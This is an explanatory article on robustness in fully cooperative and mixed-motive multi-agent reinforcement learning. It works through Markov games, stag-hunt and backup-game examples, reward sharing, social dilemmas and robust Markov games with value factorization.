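# Robustness in fully cooperative and mixed-motive multi-agent learning

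## Shared rewards, conflicting interests and the disturbances agents face

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Examples include programs that control warehouse robots, steady the voltage on a power grid, or set prices in a market. An agent's reward depends on what the others do, and since the others are also learning, conditions can change for an agent even while the environment stays the same. Robustness is the system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training, such as when a sensor fails, a wheel slips, the load gets heavier, or an unfamiliar agent replaces a familiar partner.

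In the fully cooperative, or shared-reward, setting, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at the team's expense. Agents in the mixed-motive setting have different rewards that partly agree and partly conflict, as among the firms in a supply chain or the members of a joint venture. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) places mixed-motive problems between shared reward and the zero-sum case, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and treats the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous quantity.

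Terminology varies between papers. In *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) call a task "cooperative" if all agents share one reward and "collaborative" if their rewards are similar but individual. They use "mixed" for teams that share rewards internally and compete with each other. Their "collaborative" tasks are mixed-motive, because individual rewards can diverge.

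### Markov games and partial observation

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, define it for two agents. It has a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states the environment can be in, a set $\mathcal{A}_i$ of actions open to each agent $i$, a transition rule $P$, a reward function $R_i$ for each agent and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step both agents act at once. The transition rule $P$ then gives the probability of each next state, and agent $i$ collects the reward $R_i$, which depends on the state and on both actions. A policy $\pi_i$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions; it may assign probabilities to several. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. Each agent tries to maximize its expected return,

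$$J_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

If $R_1 = R_2$, the game is a shared-reward game, and if $R_1 = -R_2$, it is zero-sum. Each additional agent adds an action set and a reward function.

Real agents seldom see the whole state. The standard model for a shared-reward team with partial views is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as having a set of agents, a set of states, an action set for each agent, a transition rule and one reward function for all agents. The model also includes a set of possible observations for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each combination of observations, and a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor. Because one observation may reveal little,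 an agent's local policy maps its whole history of actions and observations to an action. The joint policy is the collection of local policies. If the agents' rewards differ, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game.

Partial observation makes the problem far harder. When everyone sees the full state, a planner can treat the team as a single decision-maker that picks joint actions, then give each agent its part of the plan. When each agent sees only its own observations, this no longer works, and the number of candidate plans grows very quickly. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories. This gives each agent 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the pair 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Amato notes that solving a fully observed problem optimally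 takes time polynomial in its size, while a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which essentially means doubly exponential time. A broken sensor can therefore push a team from a fully observed problem toward a much harder, partially observed one.

### Best responses in two small games

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most reward given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each a best response to the rest, so that for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

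$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. In a shared-reward game the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could improve on it alone would have improved the team's result as well. The converse fails, because a team can sit in a poor equilibrium that no single member can leave profitably.

Two games with a single state and two actions illustrate most of the important points. The backup game comes from an example in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026). Each of two agents either works or rests. Both receive 1 if at least one works, and any agent that works has $c$ subtracted from its reward. The game is shared-reward when $c = 0$ and mixed-motive when $c = 0.4$, the value in the original example.

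| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Rewards, c = 0 | Equilibrium? | Rewards, c = 0.4 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 1, 1 | Yes | 0.6, 0.6 | No |
| Works | Rests | 1, 1 | Yes | 0.6, 1 | Yes |
| Rests | Works | 1, 1 | Yes | 1, 0.6 | Yes |
| Rests | Rests | 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | No |

A row is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by switching while the other stays put. When work is free and both agents work, an agent that switches to rest still gets a reward of 1, so the row is an equilibrium. At a cost of 0.4, the same switch raises the agent's reward from 0.6 to 1, so both working is no longer an equilibrium. The two remaining pure equilibria (those without randomization) each have one worker and one free-rider, an agent that gets the shared reward without working. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent works with probability 0.6. It treats the agents alike, but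 neither works in 16% of rounds.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can hunt a hare alone. With the payoffs used by Ganguly and colleagues, each hunter receives 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone receives −5, and one who takes the safe action, hunting a hare, receives 2 whatever the partner does.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 plays safe |
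|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays safe** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, because an agent that stops hunting cuts its own reward from 5 to 2. It is also an equilibrium for both to play safe, because an agent that switches to stag alone drops from 2 to −5. If the partner hunts with probability $q$, hunting earns $5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5$ on average, which exceeds the safe reward of 2 only when $q > 0.70$. This threshold depends on the payoffs. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which lower it to 0.50.

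Agents have different motives for not cooperating in the stag hunt and the costly backup game. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in the stag hunt to fear that the partner will not cooperate, and defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. In the backup game the only motive is greed, since a worker is sure of 0.6 but is tempted to rest and collect 1. The safe action is therefore to cooperate in the backup game but to defect in the stag hunt, which will matter a good deal for any method that makes agents cautious. Economists call efforts strategic substitutes when one agent's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, as in the backup game, and strategic complements when it makes the other's more worthwhile, as in the stag hunt.

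Pooling the rewards in the stag hunt removes the conflict of interest, but the agents can still miscoordinate. Suppose both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs, which is 10 if both hunt, −3 if only one hunts, and 4 if both play safe. Hunting is now worthwhile once the partner hunts with probability 0.35, half the earlier threshold, because each agent also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone. Yet playing safe together remains an equilibrium, so the agents can still settle for 4 when they could get 10.

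### Partners from another training run

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only between them. In self-play, agents run with the partners they trained with, while in cross-play they run with partners from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play as an easy substitute for tests with people, reasoning that agents which cannot coordinate with separately trained copies of themselves are unlikely to coordinate with humans. Agents trained with an existing method called SAD coordinated with their own partners but failed with every other SAD agent.

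*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) arranges the scores of independently trained pairs of agents in a square matrix, where entry $(i, j)$ is the score when the first agent from run $i$ plays with the second agent from run $j$. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score, and the difference between them indicates how much the agents rely on the partners they trained with.

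In run A of the free backup game, the first agent learns to work and the second to rest. In run B, they learn the reverse. Both pairs score a perfect 1 in self-play. Swapping partners creates one pair of workers, which scores 1, and one pair of resters, which scores 0, so the cross-play mean is 0.5. No agent had a selfish reason to rest. Each run made an arbitrary choice about which agent would work, and nothing in its training scores showed that the choice was arbitrary.

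### Where disturbances enter

A perturbation is any departure from training conditions, such as an unfamiliar partner. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts perturbations by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The agent may observe an altered state $\tilde{s}$ instead of the true state $s$, and the environment may receive an altered action $\tilde{a}$ instead of the action $a$ that the agent chose. The reward can change before it reaches the agent, as can the environment's dynamics. With several agents, perturbations can also enter through a partner's behavior.

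| Entry point | Everyday example | What picks the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Fog blurs a delivery robot's camera | Chance |
| Action | A wheel slips and the robot turns less than its controller ordered | Chance |
| Reward | A restaurant buys five-star reviews, and a recommendation program learns from them | Someone with a goal |
| Dynamics | A van carries a load heavier than any in training | The designer, who plans for the worst load within a limit |
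| Partner | A housemate stops taking out the trash on noticing that the others do it anyway | Someone with a goal |

The last column applies only to the examples, because the same entry point can be disturbed randomly or deliberately. Fog can block a camera, but a vandal can also paint over it. Gu and colleagues allow both random noise and deliberate attack at every point of the loop. For the environment, they also include shifts in the robot itself, such as a torso that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 units in length, and outside disturbances such as wind.

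A designer can assume worst-case disturbances even when no one intends harm. The designer plans for the most harmful possibility in some set, because its probability is unknown or because failure would be too serious. Gu and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. A person with a goal behaves differently from this adversary. The restaurant owner wants customers and is indifferent to the recommendation program, and the housemate wants an easier evening. Their choices do harm as a side effect, and they would stop making them if they no longer benefited.

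A partner's behavior can also change unintentionally. Ganguly and colleagues treat learning itself as a source of noise, because each learning step one agent takes changes the actions its partner will face. They model this by letting the partner's policy vary anywhere within a fixed distance of its normal one. How a disturbance is classified also depends on the agent's viewpoint. A robot whose motor misfires suffers an action perturbation, but its teammate sees only odd behavior and so experiences the same event as a perturbation of its partner.

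### Worst case, average case and recovery

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of models or behaviors against which a policy is meant to hold up. Write $J(\pi, u)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ when the perturbation $u$ occurs. The worst-case objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi, u),$$

and the inner minimum, the return under the worst member of the set, is the policy's robust value. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, pursue this aim for a single agent facing a finite list of possible environments: they look for one policy whose worst result across the list is as good as possible. The average-case objective needs a probability for each perturbation as well,

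$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \big[ J(\pi, u) \big].$$

The worst-case and average objectives can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a stag hunter knows only that the partner hunts with some probability between 0.5 and 1. In the worst case, hunting earns 10 × 0.5 − 5 = 0, so a hunter using the worst-case objective takes the safe option, which earns 2. If every probability in the range is equally likely, hunting earns 2.5 on average, so a hunter using the average objective hunts. The range matters as much as the objective. If the probability is between 0.8 and 1, hunting earns at least 3, so both objectives lead to hunting. Agents that share a reward have one $J$ and one worst case, but when rewards differ, each agent has its own, and the single maximum is replaced by a robust equilibrium, in which every agent best-responds under its own worst case.

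Holding up during a disturbance is still only half of what an operator wants. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate robustness from resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance has ended, and illustrate both with a city's power grid. On an ordinary day sensors are noisy, voltage fluctuates and local demand shifts; a robust grid runs steadily through all this. An earthquake may black out large areas. Robustness then measures how much of the service survives, and resilience how well the grid stabilizes and resumes operation afterwards. Their formulas differ in where the episode starts and in whether the disturbance goes on:

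$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Robustness is measured over an episode that begins in a normal state drawn from $\rho_0$, with the perturbation $u$ acting throughout. Resilience is measured over an episode that begins at time $t_u$ in a damaged state $s_u$ drawn from $\rho_u$, with no further perturbation. Both measures are averages, although Li and colleagues note that most research on robust learning aims at the worst case. Neither property guarantees the other. Li and colleagues, who ran more than 82,000 experiments, describe some policies that recover from many kinds of bad starting states but fail under persistent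 noise, and others that tolerate constant noise but cannot recover from an unusual state.

Both formulas use a single reward $r_t$, which suits a grid whose controllers are all responsible for the same service. When agents have separate rewards, recovery also depends on whether they expect each other to cooperate. If a temporary fault makes a stag hunter's partner miss a few hunts, the hunter's estimate of the partner's reliability may fall below 0.70. The hunter will then stay home even after the fault is repaired, with the forest unchanged and the partner willing to hunt. In the backup game, a second worker protects against the first one failing. If working reduces an agent's reward by 0.4, rather than by nothing, each agent would prefer that the other provide this protection. What must a robust algorithm handle only when interests conflict, and what must it handle only when agents share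 a reward?

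## Identifying the setting, and why it decides who pays for backup

A designer has to identify a real system's setting before answering that question. The name of the task is a poor guide, because researchers often call a task cooperative even when its agents have different rewards. Six questions are usually enough to identify the setting.

1. Do all agents receive the same reward at every step? If they do, and the learning algorithm adds no private rewards of its own, the setting is shared-reward.
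2. Does any agent bear a private cost, such as fuel, wear or computing time? If so, rewards differ even when the agents split the proceeds equally.
3. Can an agent gain by changing its behavior while the total reward falls? If so, selfish learning is likely to hurt the group.
4. Are efforts complements or substitutes? With substitutes, an agent is tempted to rest while others work. With complements, it risks working alone for nothing.
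5. Do the same agents meet repeatedly, with no known last round? If so, they can punish bad behavior later, which may sustain cooperation without any change to the rewards.
6. Will partners at deployment have the reward used in training? If not, a team that shared a reward in training may have mixed motives in use.

### Private costs in cooperative tasks

Qu and colleagues write each agent's reward as a shared part minus a private cost,

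$$u_i(a_1, \dots, a_N) = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i).$$

The backup game has this form, and so does their version of Overcooked, a popular test in which simulated cooks prepare soup together. Both agents receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot, but each agent individually loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for colliding. The reward for an onion outweighs the penalty for a few steps, but an agent scores higher by standing still if its partner will fetch the onion anyway. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to stand still.

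Designers can also create private rewards by accident. Finished soups are rare early in training, so Overcooked gives small bonuses for intermediate steps. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied a layout in which a counter separates two cooks and only one of them can supply ingredients. The cooks always shared the 20 points for a delivered soup equally. When they also shared the bonuses equally, the pair earned an average of 65.6 points per episode. When each bonus went only to the cook who performed the step, the pair averaged 0.4.

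A second comparison changed only who received the bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot. Giving 4.5 points to the cook at the pot and 1.5 to the supplier produced a return of about 68. Giving all 6 to the cook at the pot produced a return of 0.4, because the supplier largely stopped passing ingredients. Passing them was still in the supplier's interest, since it would have received half the reward for every delivery and a bonus whenever a cook picked up a valid soup. It probably never learned this, because both rewards came later and it no longer received anything when an ingredient reached the pot. Different rewards can therefore ruin a team's performance even without a real conflict of interest. The effect disappears with algorithms that combine the agents' rewards before learning from them, so a designer has to check the algorithm as well as the environment.

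### Selfish gains that lower the total

Agents can also harm one another through the environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that when an agent takes a resource, it leaves less for the others, even though its action does not directly lower their rewards. Such a conflict may not be apparent from the reward formulas.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give a sharper test. They divide policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and call a game a social dilemma if three conditions hold for every agent:

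- The total reward is higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects, whatever the others do.
- For at least one combination of the others' policies, the agent itself earns more by defecting.
- The agent earns more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls a social dilemma strict if a player gains by defecting whatever the others do, and partial if the player may gain only in some cases.

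The backup game with a working cost of 0.4 fails the first condition. The pair receives a total of 1.6 if one agent works and 1.2 if both do, so the free-rider does not harm the pair. The agents disagree only about which of them should work. The stag hunt fails the same condition when a lone hunter receives −5, because hunting alone lowers the total from 4 to −3.

In larger games nobody can check every policy, so Willis and colleagues train some agents to be selfish and others to cooperate, mix them in every proportion, and record what each kind earns. Pant and Yu use a quicker check. All agents start by contributing the same fixed share of their budgets, then one halves its contribution, and the case is flagged if that agent gains and the others lose. That agent's gain could still exceed the others' combined losses, so a designer should also add up all the agents' rewards.

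Testing can show that agents' interests conflict less than they seem to. In Externality Mushrooms, a simulated world with five agents, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of its color grow. Willis and colleagues found that even a purely selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, because the others later eat the extra green mushrooms and everyone shares the points. Selfish agents that trained together from the start failed to learn about this delayed benefit and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. A separate group, which trained first alone and then with more and more partners, did learn about it, and making that group share rewards slightly lowered its results.

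Repeated play can weaken the temptation to defect, since an agent may cooperate now to avoid punishment later. But if both agents in a strict dilemma know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. What they do in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, so neither cooperates there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but Willis and colleagues note that the bad equilibria remain.

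### Cooperation as a continuous quantity

A game can be mostly cooperative or barely so. Pant and Yu express this with a weight $D_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much agent $i$ values agent $j$'s payoff $v_j$ compared with its own:

$$u_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\, v_j.$$

If all the weights are 0, each agent maximizes only its own payoff, and if they are all 1, every agent maximizes the total payoff. The weights can also be unequal, as in Pant and Yu's model of a joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD panels. They set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's at 0.64, because Sony depended on Samsung's factories more than Samsung depended on Sony.

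Their benchmark suite, Coopetition-Gym, contains twenty simulated environments. A user can keep the payoffs fixed and train agents on private rewards, the weighted rewards above, or the average payoff of all agents. Pant and Yu compared algorithms whose agents learn independently with algorithms that use information from all agents during training. In 11 of the twenty environments, replacing private rewards with weighted ones changed which type performed better. So a ranking of algorithms under one mix of motives is weak evidence about their ranking under another.

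Willis and colleagues instead have agents exchange parts of their rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward $r_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

$$r_i' = s\, r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

When $s = 1$, each agent keeps all of its own reward. When $s = 1/n$, every agent receives the average reward, making this a shared-reward game. The largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate indicates how strong the conflict is. A lower threshold means a stronger conflict, because agents must share more of their rewards before they all prefer to cooperate.

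They estimated the threshold in two games with seven agents each, where a full team reward corresponds to $s \approx 0.14$. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from patches that never regrow once bare, and the threshold lay between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, and the threshold lay between 0.25 and 0.29. In a recorded game of Clean Up after training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time, picked no apples, and earned only its share of the others' harvest.

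### The backup game when workers fail

Suppose that each worker in the backup game fails with probability $p$ and pays the cost $c$ anyway. If failures are independent, one worker succeeds with probability $1-p$, and at least one of two succeeds with probability $1-p^2$. The second worker therefore raises the chance of success by

$$(1-p^2) - (1-p) = p(1-p).$$

This is never more than 0.25, its value at $p = 0.5$. Backup helps little when faults are rare, because the first worker seldom needs it, or when they are common, because the second worker is likely to fail too. Workers that tend to fail together, perhaps because they share a power supply, gain even less from backup.

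Success is worth 1 to each agent, so a selfish agent backs up a working partner only if $p(1-p) > c$. At a cost of 0.4 it never does, however unreliable the partner is. But success is worth 2 to the pair, so backup raises the pair's total whenever $2p(1-p) > 0.4$, which holds for $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

| Fault rate $p$ | Total with one worker | Total with two workers | Best number of workers for the pair | Number of workers in a pure equilibrium |
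|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |

At a fault rate of 0.4, each agent earns 0.44 if both work. An agent that switches to resting raises its own reward to 0.60 and cuts its partner's to 0.20. It gains 0.16 while its partner loses 0.24, so the total falls by 0.08. The chance that the job gets done falls from 84% to 60%.

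When the fault rate exceeds 0.6, a selfish agent will not work even if the other rests, because its chance of success is lower than the cost of working. At 0.7 both agents rest and earn nothing, although each would earn 0.11 if both worked. The type of game therefore changes as the machines wear out, even though the rewards stay the same. By the three conditions above, it is not a social dilemma below a fault rate of about 0.28, is a partial dilemma from there to 0.6, and is a strict one from 0.6 to about 0.72.

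If work carries no penalty, both agents work at any fault rate between 0 and 1, because backup raises the chance of success. Faults also remove the arbitrary choice that separately trained pairs made in the fault-free game, because an agent that rests now lowers its own expected reward.

Redundancy is therefore a public good in the mixed-motive game, because both agents benefit from it but only the one that provides it gives up reward. A designer can expect a spare agent that learns well to help a shared-reward team, but an agent that learns equally well may stay idle if helping lowers its individual reward.

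This conclusion depends on efforts being substitutes. Suppose instead that the job succeeds only if both agents work and neither fails. If its partner works, an agent earns $(1-p)^2 - 0.4$ by working and nothing by resting. It therefore prefers to work as long as $p$ is below about 0.37, the same point at which the pair stops benefiting from the job. Neither agent can free-ride, because the job fails if either rests. Faults do harm by discouraging the partner, whose effort is more likely to be wasted. Pant and Yu build a similar dependence into their environments with a bonus proportional to the geometric mean of all contributions, which is zero if any agent contributes nothing.

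### Paying both agents the total

If an agent withholds backup because the effort is deducted only from its own reward, then giving both agents the pair's total reward should restore backup. At a fault rate of 0.4, each agent then receives 0.80 on average if one works and 0.88 if both do, so the second agent works. At a fault rate of 0.1, each receives 1.40 if one works and 1.18 if both do, so the second agent rests. The agents now provide backup only when it raises the pair's total reward.

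Partial sharing can be enough to make agents back each other up. If both agents keep a fraction $s$ of their rewards and exchange the rest, each bears only $0.4s$ of its own working cost but still receives the full benefit of a higher chance of success, because success pays both agents the same amount. Each agent therefore backs up its partner if $s < p(1-p)/0.4$, a threshold of 0.6 when the fault rate is 0.4. In Pant and Yu's terms, each agent must then give its partner's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own.

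The agents must share costs as well as rewards. They already receive equal rewards for success, so pooling only those would change nothing. A designer who cannot measure effort could instead give each agent a reward of 2 for success and let it bear its own cost. This creates the same incentive, but the extra reward has to come from outside the pair. That is easy in a simulation, where rewards are just numbers, but expensive when rewards are money.

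Willis and colleagues proved that enough reward sharing makes cooperation every agent's best choice in any social dilemma that meets their definition. The stag hunt above does not meet it, so hunters who pool their rewards can still end up playing safe. The method also requires binding agreements and a currency that all agents value equally. Sharing equally can make agents give up more of their rewards than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, three agents form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next. Each agent can keep three quarters of its rewards if it shares only with the agent that helps it, but only three fifths if it shares equally with both of the others.

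Giving every agent the total reward is simplest when one designer controls all the rewards, as when a single company owns every robot in a warehouse. The designer must also keep that control during deployment. Suppose an agent trained with no penalty for working meets another company's agent, which loses 0.4 in reward when it works. At a fault rate of 0.4, the second agent rests as long as the first one works, and the chance of success falls from 84% to 60%, even though the first agent still does what it learned to do.

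Pooling rewards also makes learning harder, because each agent has to work out how much its own actions contributed to a result that depends on everyone. This problem is called credit assignment. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that it eases as an agent's reward depends less on what the others do. In the backup game, at a fault rate of 0.4, a selfish agent with a working partner needs about 60 trials each of working and resting before the advantage of resting is twice its standard error. With pooled rewards, working has the advantage, but the agent needs about 940 trials of each to reach the same threshold, because the advantage is smaller and the rewards vary more.

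How much this matters depends on the task. Urgun and Gungor found that agents learned nothing useful in either of two Overcooked layouts when the split delivery reward was their only reward. In a shorter foraging task, adding a hand-designed bonus to the task reward made little difference. Pant and Yu report that three algorithms broke down in all 39 runs on one environment when agents received the average payoff, but in only 4 of 39 when agents received private rewards. However, the same algorithms failed under every type of reward in a shorter experiment, so reward sharing cannot fully explain the failures.

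Poor credit assignment can leave agents idle even when they have no selfish incentive to be. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem in older systems and in teams of language models. One remedy is to reward each agent with its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the team's result over every order in which agents could join the team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that the computation needed to estimate these values grows combinatorially with the number of agents, which makes the method impractical for large teams.

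A designer may therefore do better to have agents share only part of their rewards. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues got their best results when agents kept as much of their own reward as the threshold allowed, rather than receiving the full team reward. The researchers suggest that keeping more of their own reward made credit assignment easier and discouraged laziness in the agents. They used only five training runs per condition and did not test this explanation separately, but the result is a reason to try partial sharing first.

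## Choosing an objective: one worst case for the team or one for each agent

How the designer divides rewards determines what each agent optimizes when the environment behaves as expected. The designer must also decide which errors in the environment model the agents should guard against, and whether they should all plan for the same error. Agents that plan for different errors can conflict even if they share every reward.

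### Robust Markov games

A robust Markov game starts from an ordinary Markov game, called the nominal game, which is the designer's best guess at the environment. Each agent $i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ of transition rules and reward functions, and judges a joint policy by its robust value over that set,

$$V_i(\pi) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}_i} J_i(\pi, u).$$

A robust Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these robust values. Each agent takes its partners' policies as given, so this objective does not make agents cautious about their partners' behavior. Game theorists call the imaginary opponent that selects $u$ "nature".

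Most methods require a rectangular uncertainty set. An s-rectangular set lets nature choose independently in each state, and an (s,a)-rectangular set also lets it choose independently for each joint action. Suppose a warehouse has exactly one wet aisle. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can still make whichever aisle the robots enter the wet one. That exaggerates the danger, but it lets a planner work out the worst case one step at a time, backward from the last. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* that without rectangularity even a single agent's robust problem can be NP-hard, which means there is probably no efficient way to solve it.

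The designer also sets the size of the uncertainty set. For example, if a delivery succeeds with probability 0.9, and success is worth 10 and failure 0, its nominal value is 9. A total-variation set of radius 0.2 allows up to 0.2 of the probability to move from success to failure, which lowers the worst-case value to 7. A contamination set of level 0.2 allows any outcome 20% of the time and keeps the nominal probabilities the other 80%, so the worst-case value is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

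### One decision problem for the whole team

Suppose that all agents share a reward, see the full state and use the same (s,a)-rectangular set. Their robust values are then identical, so a planner can again choose a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ for the whole team. The best robust value of each joint action satisfies

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,\mathbf{a}}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')\Big],$$

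where $\mathcal{P}_{s,\mathbf{a}}$ contains the possible probabilities of the next state. This equation has exactly one solution, and choosing the joint action with the highest $Q$ in each state is optimal. The planner can therefore give each agent a fixed list of actions, and the team needs neither messages nor randomness.

As in any shared-reward game, the best joint policy is also an equilibrium, here a robust one, though worse equilibria may exist.

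### Separate fears on a shared trip

The common set is essential. Two agents must meet on route A or route B. A meeting on either route is worth 3 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. Agent 1 fears that route A is worth only 1, perhaps because it trained on data from a flood there, and agent 2 has the same fear about route B. Their robust payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
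|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes A** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 takes B** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Agent 1 now prefers to meet on B and agent 2 on A, although any meeting would reward them equally. If each takes its preferred route, they never meet. Meeting on A and meeting on B are both robust equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent takes its preferred route with probability 3/4, and they meet in only 3/8 of trials. If neither agent's worst case occurs, each then averages a reward of 1.125 instead of 3.

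The designer has to make both agents guard against every possibility that either one considers. Pooling their rewards cannot help, since the rewards are already equal. If both agents allow for either route being bad, meeting on A and meeting on B each have a robust value of 1 for both, and the agents only need a convention for choosing between them.

When agents have different rewards, they can have different worst cases even if they share an uncertainty set, because an event that hurts one agent may help another. Roch and Wang (2026) call this a "player-specific environment" in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* and point out that a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum under it. Suppose two players bet 1 against each other on an event whose probability neither knows. Each player's worst case is a certain loss, so each has a robust value of −1, even though one player's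 loss is always the other's gain.

Robust equilibria exist under standard conditions if the game has a fixed number of steps or discounts later rewards. If agents maximize their average reward over unlimited time, an equilibrium in policies that stay fixed over time may not exist. Roch and Wang construct a zero-sum counterexample with three states, in which a change in an agent's policy lets nature trap play in a different group of states. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if play can always get from any state to any other, whatever the agents and nature do.

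### Robust value factorization

The learning algorithm can also introduce separate worst cases into a team that shares a reward. Many algorithms train agents together, using everyone's observations, but have each agent act on its own. Value factorization makes this possible by giving each agent its own value function, built so that the agents' highest-valued individual actions together form the team's best joint action. VDN, the simplest version, adds the individual values to get the team's value. QMIX combines them with a neural network in which a higher individual value never lowers the team's value, and QTRAN imposes looser constraints.

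*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong if each agent uses the worst case of its own value function. In the paper's example, two agents have two actions each, and one of two models is true.

| | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 1, action 2 | Agent 2, action 1 | Agent 2, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
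| Model 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The team's value is the sum of the two agents' values under the true model. If both agents choose action 1, or both choose action 2, the team gets 0.7 under either model, which is the best possible guarantee. But if each agent chooses by the bottom row, agent 1 chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1, and the team gets only 0.6 under model 2.

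The paper's remedy is to compute every agent's values under one model, the one that is worst for the team's best robust joint action. The argument works if that model is also the worst for every other joint action. An (s,a)-rectangular set contains such a model, because the worst cases for all the joint actions can be combined in one model. The two-model example is not rectangular, and using a single model does not help there. Under model 1 the agents choose the pair of actions that guarantees 0.6, and under model 2 they choose the opposite pair, which guarantees only 0.4. Qu, Yeh and colleagues fix the example by taking one agent's values from each model.

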